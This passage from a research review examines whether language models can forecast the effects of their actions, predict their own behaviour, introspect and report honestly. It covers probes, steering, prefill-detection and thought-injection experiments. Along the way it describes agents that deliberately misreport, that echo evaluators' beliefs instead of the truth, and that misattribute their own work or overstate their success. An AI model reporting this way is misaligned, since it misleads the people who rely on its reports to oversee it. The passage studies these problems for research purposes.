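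A score encourages honesty only in a model that tries to score well, for instance because its developers train it to. For any other model, the score only measures accuracy. A penalty of 0.49 could come from a recommender that has inaccurate estimates of its posts' effects or from one that deliberately misreports them.

### How well models forecast the results of actions

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, had agents predict the results of individual actions in a simulated household described in text. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model predicted what it would see after each of four possible actions, one of which would fail. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, described 86 per cent of the failing actions as if they had worked. In one case, the agent was standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. It predicted that going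 to the garbage can would reveal the CD, when nothing would happen, and then rated this move above picking the CD up.

The researchers also gave the models different notes about each action and recorded how often they chose the best one:

| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
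| What would really happen | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models did read the notes, because notes that swapped success and failure made their choices worse. Their own forecasts made little difference, mainly because the forecasts were either wrong or repeated what the models already took into account. The two larger models mostly predicted failure in cases where they had already ranked the failing action last. Such forecasts do little to improve an agent's choices, but the overlap is encouraging for measuring its beliefs, since it suggests that the larger models' forecasts and choices rely on much the same beliefs.

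Better performance doesn't show that a model's forecasts are accurate, though. Over whole tasks, writing forecasts raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, although two thirds of the objects it predicted it would find weren't there. Chen and Chen attribute the gain to the model reminding itself of what it already believed. Training can make forecasts more accurate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training a model to predict its environment's responses raised the accuracy of its predictions during computer terminal tasks from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

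Forecasting is much harder when other people are acting too. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used records of human games of Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Given the board and one player's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 7.5 per cent of the time. Given everyone's orders, it was right 40.5 per cent of the time. Assuming that the one player's orders succeeded and nobody else moved would have been right 7.7 per cent of the time.

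These scores could make a model seem worse at estimating its influence than it is. If a forecaster says 0.7 and 0.2 when the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, both forecasts are too high by 0.1, but the difference between them, which measures the influence, is correct at 0.5. Errors about what rivals will do may cancel in the same way, which is another reason to ask for both forecasts.

### Predicting one's own behaviour and success

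Researchers have also tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's answers. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting its own answers, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o's.

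Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Binder and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of introspection, meaning access to facts about itself that the model couldn't have got from its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other researchers' rival explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves and each model is most similar to itself.

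The advantage was also limited to short answers. Models couldn't predict features of a story or review they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", at 76.5 per cent against 74.5.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested broader tendencies, such as giving in to pressure or misusing a tool. They asked 12 models how often they would do such things in various conditions and compared the answers with measured rates. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Frontier models showed no clear improvement. Asking about "you" did lower the reported rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points compared with asking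 about AI agents in general.

Models' forecasts of their own success are too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had another copy of the same model read each solution and estimate the chance that it was right.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
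| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Before any work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99 per cent. Claude's estimates fell from 58 to 17 per cent as the work progressed, but they fell slightly more for solutions that succeeded than for those that failed. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps between predicted and actual success on terminal tasks, ranging from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

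Calculating influence requires a forecast of success with the agent and an estimate of the chance of success without it. In the programming tasks, the chance without the agent is about zero because a bug won't fix itself, so by overestimating their success, these models also overestimated their influence. But the tribe that performs a ritual before sunrise can predict success with complete confidence and be right every time, although it has no influence on the sunrise.

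A model can also know what it will do without knowing what its actions would cause. The mistaken recommender could correctly predict that it will show the neutral post and still be wrong about what the polarising post would cause. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own answer by internally running the computation that would produce it. That method doesn't predict how a user will react.

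For the same reason, a generic answer can forecast effects well even when it doesn't count as self-knowledge. The polarising post rouses the same share of users whichever system shows it, so a recommender can predict that share without introspection. It may still need introspection to report which prediction it's acting on.

### Whether the reported belief is behind the choice

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests this by collecting a model's belief and its decision about the same case in separate runs. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 50 per cent chance of being ill, then treats 50 of them and sends the rest home. It turns out that 40 of the treated patients were ill, but only 10 of the others were. If the model had based its decisions only on the belief it reported, each group would have contained about 25 ill patients. Its decisions must therefore have used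 information that its reports left out.

In general, once we know the reported belief, the decision should carry no further information about the true state. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that this holds even if we don't know the model's preferences. However the model weighs missed illnesses against needless treatment, the weights are the same for two patients with the same chance of being ill. The proof also allows for some randomness in the choices.

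The test assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the decision and the illness. A model that preferred treating older patients for reasons unrelated to illness would fail the test if older patients were also ill more often. The researchers accept this limitation because behaviour alone can't distinguish such a preference from a belief.

A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first condition, so the test has a second. As the reported probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards decisions that suit an ill patient. If both conditions hold, the data are compatible with a nearly rational agent that believes what it reports. This doesn't prove that the model believes it, since a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

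The researchers used four diagnostic tasks of 200 cases each. Two drew on real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. In each case, GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict the illness from the reported probability, then gave it the decision as well. Adding the decision reduced the program's error by 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. In four combinations the decision didn't help at all, so a model can fail the statistical test even when the gap is negligible. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed and only one, Llama on fever,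 clearly failed.

An experimenter could adapt the test to beliefs about influence, but the fact in question has to be settled before the model acts. If that fact were the user's later opinion, even an honest recommender would fail, because the polarising post itself rouses people. The experimenter could toss a coin before each session to decide whether posts have their usual effects or none, and give the model imperfect clues, such as a page of recent logs. One copy of the model would make the two forecasts, and another would choose a post. If, among sessions with the same forecasts, the model shows the polarising post more often when posts have effects, its choices must depend on something about its influence that it didn't report.

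### Questions that nobody can check

Nobody can observe a user's opinion directly. Developers can run surveys, but users may not answer frankly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether training can make an AI system report honestly on such variables, which are "latent" for the people asking.

The paper uses one causal influence diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's subjective model. Both contain the same variables, and the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's real value, and honest if it gives the value most probable in the agent's own diagram, given what the agent has observed. For example, a football referee who disallows a good goal because he wrongly thinks someone has bribed his linesmen is honest but not truthful.

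*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows in its main theorem why rewarding true answers can fail to make an agent honest, even if every reward during training is correct. Rewarding true answers seems natural because, as the paper also proves, a very capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

Suppose developers train a recommender to say whether each user is angry, and check its answers against surveys. During training, every user answers the surveys frankly. One possible recommender learns to report how the user feels, and another learns to report what the survey will show. Both give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favor either one. Later, users start hiding their anger in the surveys. The first recommender still reports that these users are angry, while the second reports that they are calm.

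The proof generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside training, and that the training method doesn't favour one agent over another when they perform equally well. Training might then produce the second kind of agent. If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes during training, a further theorem shows that every optimal agent will repeat them. Unlike the main theorem, this one assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, so it doesn't cover a system whose predictions people act on.

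Adding correct examples therefore can't guarantee honesty unless they cover every situation in which the evaluator would be wrong. Scored forecasts remain useful for outcomes that people can observe, but according to the paper they solve a different problem. A scoring rule gives an agent a reason to be honest while someone is rewarding it, whereas the developers want an agent that stays honest without a reward. The theorem doesn't rule out training methods that favour honest agents for some reason other than performance, or methods that use the network's internal activity as feedback. Better instruments would also help, because they would leave fewer variables latent.

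The theorem covers questions about the values of variables, and the researchers leave questions about causal structure for later work. But the same difficulty seems likely to arise there, because an agent that reports whatever its evaluators would believe about its influence will look honest as long as the evaluators are right.

How worrying this is depends on how often training produces such agents, which the theorem does not estimate. The argument applies to any goal that training fails to distinguish from another, not just to honesty. Developers could get some evidence by building cases where they know the truth but an ordinary evaluator would be fooled, keeping those cases out of training, and checking which answer the model gives.

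## Evidence from inside language models

Two recommenders may give the same answers about their influence even though one reports its own estimate and the other predicts what its evaluators expect. Researchers can look for the difference in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, the model that walked into walls, each list has 2,880 numbers.

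### Reading a quantity and changing it

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations. Suppose a language model acts as the recommender. Half its sessions begin with logs in which the polarising post rouses six in ten users, and the other half with logs in which it rouses one in ten. An experimenter records the activations, fits a weight to each one so that the weighted sum separates the two kinds of session, and tests the weights on new sessions.

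If the probe works, the activations contain information about what the post does, but the recommender may not use it. A probe can pick up anything that correlates with the quantity, including numbers later layers ignore. To test whether the recommender uses the information, the experimenter has to change the activations while the network runs, either by adding a fixed list of numbers (steering) or by copying in activations from another run (patching). If shifting the activations from "six in ten" towards "one in ten" makes the recommender switch to the neutral post, that is evidence that its choice depended on them.

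G. and Lindsey could read from Llama-3.1-70B's activations how uncertain the model was about the next word, but steering the activations along the direction used for that reading barely changed the uncertainty. They could also read how surprising the latest word had been, and steering along the direction for surprise did change the model's uncertainty about the next word.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the edit may have missed a second copy of the information in the network.

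### Whether a model takes a word as its own

Some developers let users write the start of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used prefilling to test how Claude models distinguish their own words from text inserted into their replies. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

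Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. While the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply, Lindsey added a "concept vector" for bread to its activations. This vector is the model's activations when it is asked to talk about bread, minus its average activations for 100 other words. This time the model often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

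Three controls narrow down the explanation:

- Lindsey added the vector for a random other word, to check that the effect depended on the concept matching the reply and not on interference of any kind.
- Adding the bread vector after the forced reply, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect.
- Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence under the same interference, to check that the vector hadn't simply overwritten what it read.

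The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words on nine models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1, all now old. Apologies fell most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the others showed a smaller drop. The paper plots the apology rates but doesn't give the numbers. A model that first claimed the word and then backed away from its own explanation didn't count as apologising, a generous rule that lowers the rates.

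The text of the conversation was the same with and without the vector, so the model's verdict must depend partly on its earlier activations. It's less clear what those activations represent. They may hold a plan to say "bread", or the vector may have made bread seem related to the sentence and therefore a sensible answer.

G. and Lindsey found something similar by patching activations. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone else had written, or "prefilled", the start of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that its own answer had been prefilled. This worked for all eight topics they tried, with at least one timing of the patch. They also prefilled an answer about haggis and patched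 in the activations for the haggis request, and the model no longer reported a prefill. They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. But replacing all the stored activations for a question is close to replacing the question, so the model may only have judged whether the answer fitted what it had been asked.

Recognising one's own output matters for believed influence because an agent has to know which events were its own actions before it can learn what those actions cause. In Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine example, the deluded player went wrong by treating its own pulls as an expert's. Lindsey's test measures whether a model accepts a word such as "bread" as intended, but not how the model expects the word to affect the reader.

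Models are also unreliable at recognising their own output when nobody touches their activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, such as its taste in video games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where it was, and never denied writing its own. The strongest prompting tested raised this to 95 per cent for inserted reasoning. On records of programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the work as theirs if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successes. Models seem to confuse whether they did the work with whether it was good, which makes their answers harder to use as evidence of what they count as their own actions.

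### Thinking about aquariums on request

Lindsey also tested whether models could regulate their internal states. Lindsey told a model to write out an unrelated sentence and, while writing, either to think about aquariums or not to think about them. Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activations while it wrote the sentence matched the concept vector for aquariums.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it somewhat when told not to, as people do. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. Mentioning aquariums in a positive or negative remark, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had a much weaker effect or none. In Opus 4.1, the representation had returned to its ordinary level by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output.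 In the Claude 3 models, it was still present at that layer.

This is actual influence, though unusual because the variable is inside the agent. The result doesn't show that the model knows it has this influence. Lindsey suggests that the prompt may simply mark a topic as worth attending to, through the same mechanism that lets a model talk about a topic on request, and notes that the ability may not require introspection.

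### Doubts about the introspection tests

Most of the criticism concerns a different test in Lindsey's paper. The experimenter tells a model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its network, adds a concept vector on some trials, and asks whether the model detects a thought and what it is about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without a vector.

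*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection 54 per cent of the time and Llama 32 per cent. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd but not identify it, and then guess.

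Their controls also show how easily an injection produces false claims. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and answered yes 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they trusted, Qwen detected real injections at higher rates than these, but at many other layers it was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general tendency to say yes confounds the test in small models, but may not do so in a model as large as Opus 4.

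*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions what that detection involves. A model might represent its own state as a state, or it might only be sensitive to irregularities and report them afterwards. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues in reply that noticing an internally caused change can count as introspection if the model's report depends on the change through internal processing and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

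The "apple" objection doesn't apply to the disowned-word test in the same way, because the model never has to name the concept, and the effect depends on whether the concept matches the forced word. Lindsey also found that this test worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, while the layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no effect on this test. So a finding about one of these abilities may not apply to the other.

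A more general worry is **causal bypassing**, which Morris and Plunkett (2025) named in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention can change a model's internal state and, by a separate route, change its report to match. The report is then accurate but doesn't depend on the state. Suppose developers train a recommender on examples in which posts rouse people, and it begins both to say that posts do this and to choose posts accordingly. Training might have taught it the statement and the choices separately, with no shared belief behind them. Morris and Plunkett consider thought injection the only experiment so far that effectively rules this out. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays the argument that an injected vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

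Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training on correct self-reports led to bypassing. They got more accurate reports, especially on unfamiliar data, by altering the model's internal values during training and teaching it to report the altered values. Training a model to report its believed influence would probably require the same approach.

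A model's activations can also contain information that contradicts its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anything had been injected into its earlier context, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting the injections. These signs faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model that says it can't influence something could still represent it internally as something it can influence.

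### The gap between belief and action

Researchers can also compare a model's activations with its choices. Okcu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a nine-by-nine grid in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. They collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. At every step, the model saw the whole grid but no record of its earlier moves.

They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its preferences, they assumed that it tends to choose moves that lead to states it values:

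P(move) is proportional to exp(value of the state that the move leads to).

They fitted the values that made its actual moves most likely, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The **belief–action gap** is then

(highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move),

where both expectations use the beliefs that the probes read. In an invented example from the paper, moving up is worth 3.95 and the agent moves right, which is worth 2.47, so the gap is 1.48.

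The average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model choose without reasoning and 0.27 after it reasoned, so its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better after reasoning. But the probes were less accurate at identifying those beliefs after reasoning. In states they hadn't been trained on, they identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. The model may have become less certain of its position, or the information may have moved away from the three tokens that the probes read.

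The size of the gap depends on the fitted values, which are rough estimates. They predicted only 29 per cent of moves without reasoning and 45 per cent with it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the fall in the gap could partly reflect a change in the values.

The formula has a bigger limitation as a measure of believed influence, because it uses the state that each move actually leads to. If the model wrongly expected to pass through a wall, its move would make sense given that belief, but the calculation would record a gap between belief and action.

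In three collisions, the model correctly reported the wall, which is evidence against this explanation for those cases. These came from a set of 13 decisions chosen mostly because something had gone wrong. In a separate comparison on 15 states, the model's answers about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes on its original activations were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. The model could state where the walls were when asked, but it may not have retrieved that information when it moved.

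When the model changed its preferred move during reasoning, the correctness of its answers about the current state rarely changed. In the decisions where the researchers also asked it about the state, its preferred move changed 682 times, and correctness changed in only 14 of those cases.

The researchers then tried to change the model's choice directly. When they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the second-favourite move was correct, that move became the favourite in every case where the model had been fairly unsure, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had been almost certain. Adding a neutral sentence changed the favourite in 9.6 per cent of cases. Edits to the activations had much less effect. A steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a random vector. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve or so reasoning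 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

A probe could read how decided the model was from those same tokens, so this is another quantity that is easy to read but hard to use to change the model's behavior. Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model ignores the information. The edits left the rest of the written reasoning in place, and the model had usually settled on a move about halfway through it, so it could have recovered its choice from the earlier text.

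### Proprioception

Proprioception is a person's sense of where their limbs are. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, uses the word for a trained ability to report internal states that an outsider with full access to the network can check. The state must not be visible in the text, and the report must change when the state does, even if the text stays the same.

Geiping's main example is routing. Many language models contain groups of small networks called experts, and at each layer a router sends every token to a few of them. A model might be asked which expert the router at layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Geiping trained models first on fixed question templates and then on conversations the models had generated themselves. Training changes the routing, so Geiping took each correct answer from the same pass through the network that the model was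 learning from.

The main test model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, chooses among 32 experts in a layer. After training on this question alone, it was right 70.5 per cent of the time in conversation. Guessing would get 3.1 per cent, and always giving the most common answer for that word and layer would get 19 per cent. Other questions were harder:

| Question about a given token | Correct after training | Best lookup from past answers |
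|---|---|---|
| How uncertain was the next-word prediction? | 53.8% | 21.8% |
| Which expert had a given rank? | 26.5% | 8.6% |
| From which layer was the final prediction settled? | 42.1% | 40.2% |
| What share of the routing weight did the top expert get? | 8.4% | 5.6% |

The model could be sensing its routing or recalculating it from the text. Geiping tested this using tiny rounding differences, which sometimes send the same text to a different expert. In those cases the model named one of the two candidates but was effectively guessing which, so it failed to track a change that did not show in the text. When Geiping forced a change in the routing, the models from the second stage of training did better than chance, except when the new expert was random.

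All of this is self-monitoring, because the model never has to change its routing or predict what its outputs will do. The paper's closest evidence about control is a side effect. After training on routing, models were less likely to claim human abilities, such as being able to scratch someone's head. Claudius made this kind of claim when it promised to deliver goods in person. But a change in what a model says about its body could come from a change in how it talks, rather than in what it treats as within its control.

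### An experiment on believed influence

To find a representation of believed influence, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's actual influence, give the agent evidence of the change, and keep everything else as similar as possible. With a language model as the recommender, four sets of logs would do:

| Logs | Roused after polarising | Roused after neutral | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
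| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

In both logs A and logs D, 35 per cent of users become angry if each post goes to half of them, so a probe that had only learned to detect angry users couldn't tell the two apart. The experimenter could also keep logs A and tell the model that a coin toss will replace its choice. The posts would have the same effects as before, but the model's own influence would be zero. If the probe still read 0.5, it would be measuring the effect of the posts rather than the model's influence.

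The experimenter next alters the reading by adding the average difference in activations (A minus B) to a session with logs B. The model should then act as if its influence were 0.5. Two tasks can show whether the edit changed the model's belief about its influence or only made it prefer one post. In the first, the recommender earns a point for each roused user and loses 0.2 points for showing the polarising post. In the second, it earns a point for each calm user and loses 0.2 points for showing the neutral post.

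| Task | Best post with logs B | Best post after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rouse users | Neutral (0.6 against 0.4) | Polarising (0.4 against 0.1) |
| Calm users | Polarising (0.4 against 0.2) | Neutral (0.7 against 0.4) |

If the edit changed a belief about influence, it should move the model's choices in opposite directions in the two tasks and move its two forecasts apart by about 0.5. An edit that only made the polarising post more attractive would move both choices in the same direction. A random vector of the same size should have none of these effects.

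Of the experiments above, Okcu and colleagues' comes closest to the missing one. Among other things, they asked the model whether each move would hit a wall and where it would lead. But the moves had the same effects in every run, the published accuracy figures cover the model's answers about the current state of the grid, and the edits targeted its choice of move. Their grid would suit the missing experiment well. In half the runs, the experimenter could swap the left and right controls and tell the model so in the prompt. Copying the representation of "swapped" into an ordinary run should then make the model reverse its left and right moves but not its up and down moves.
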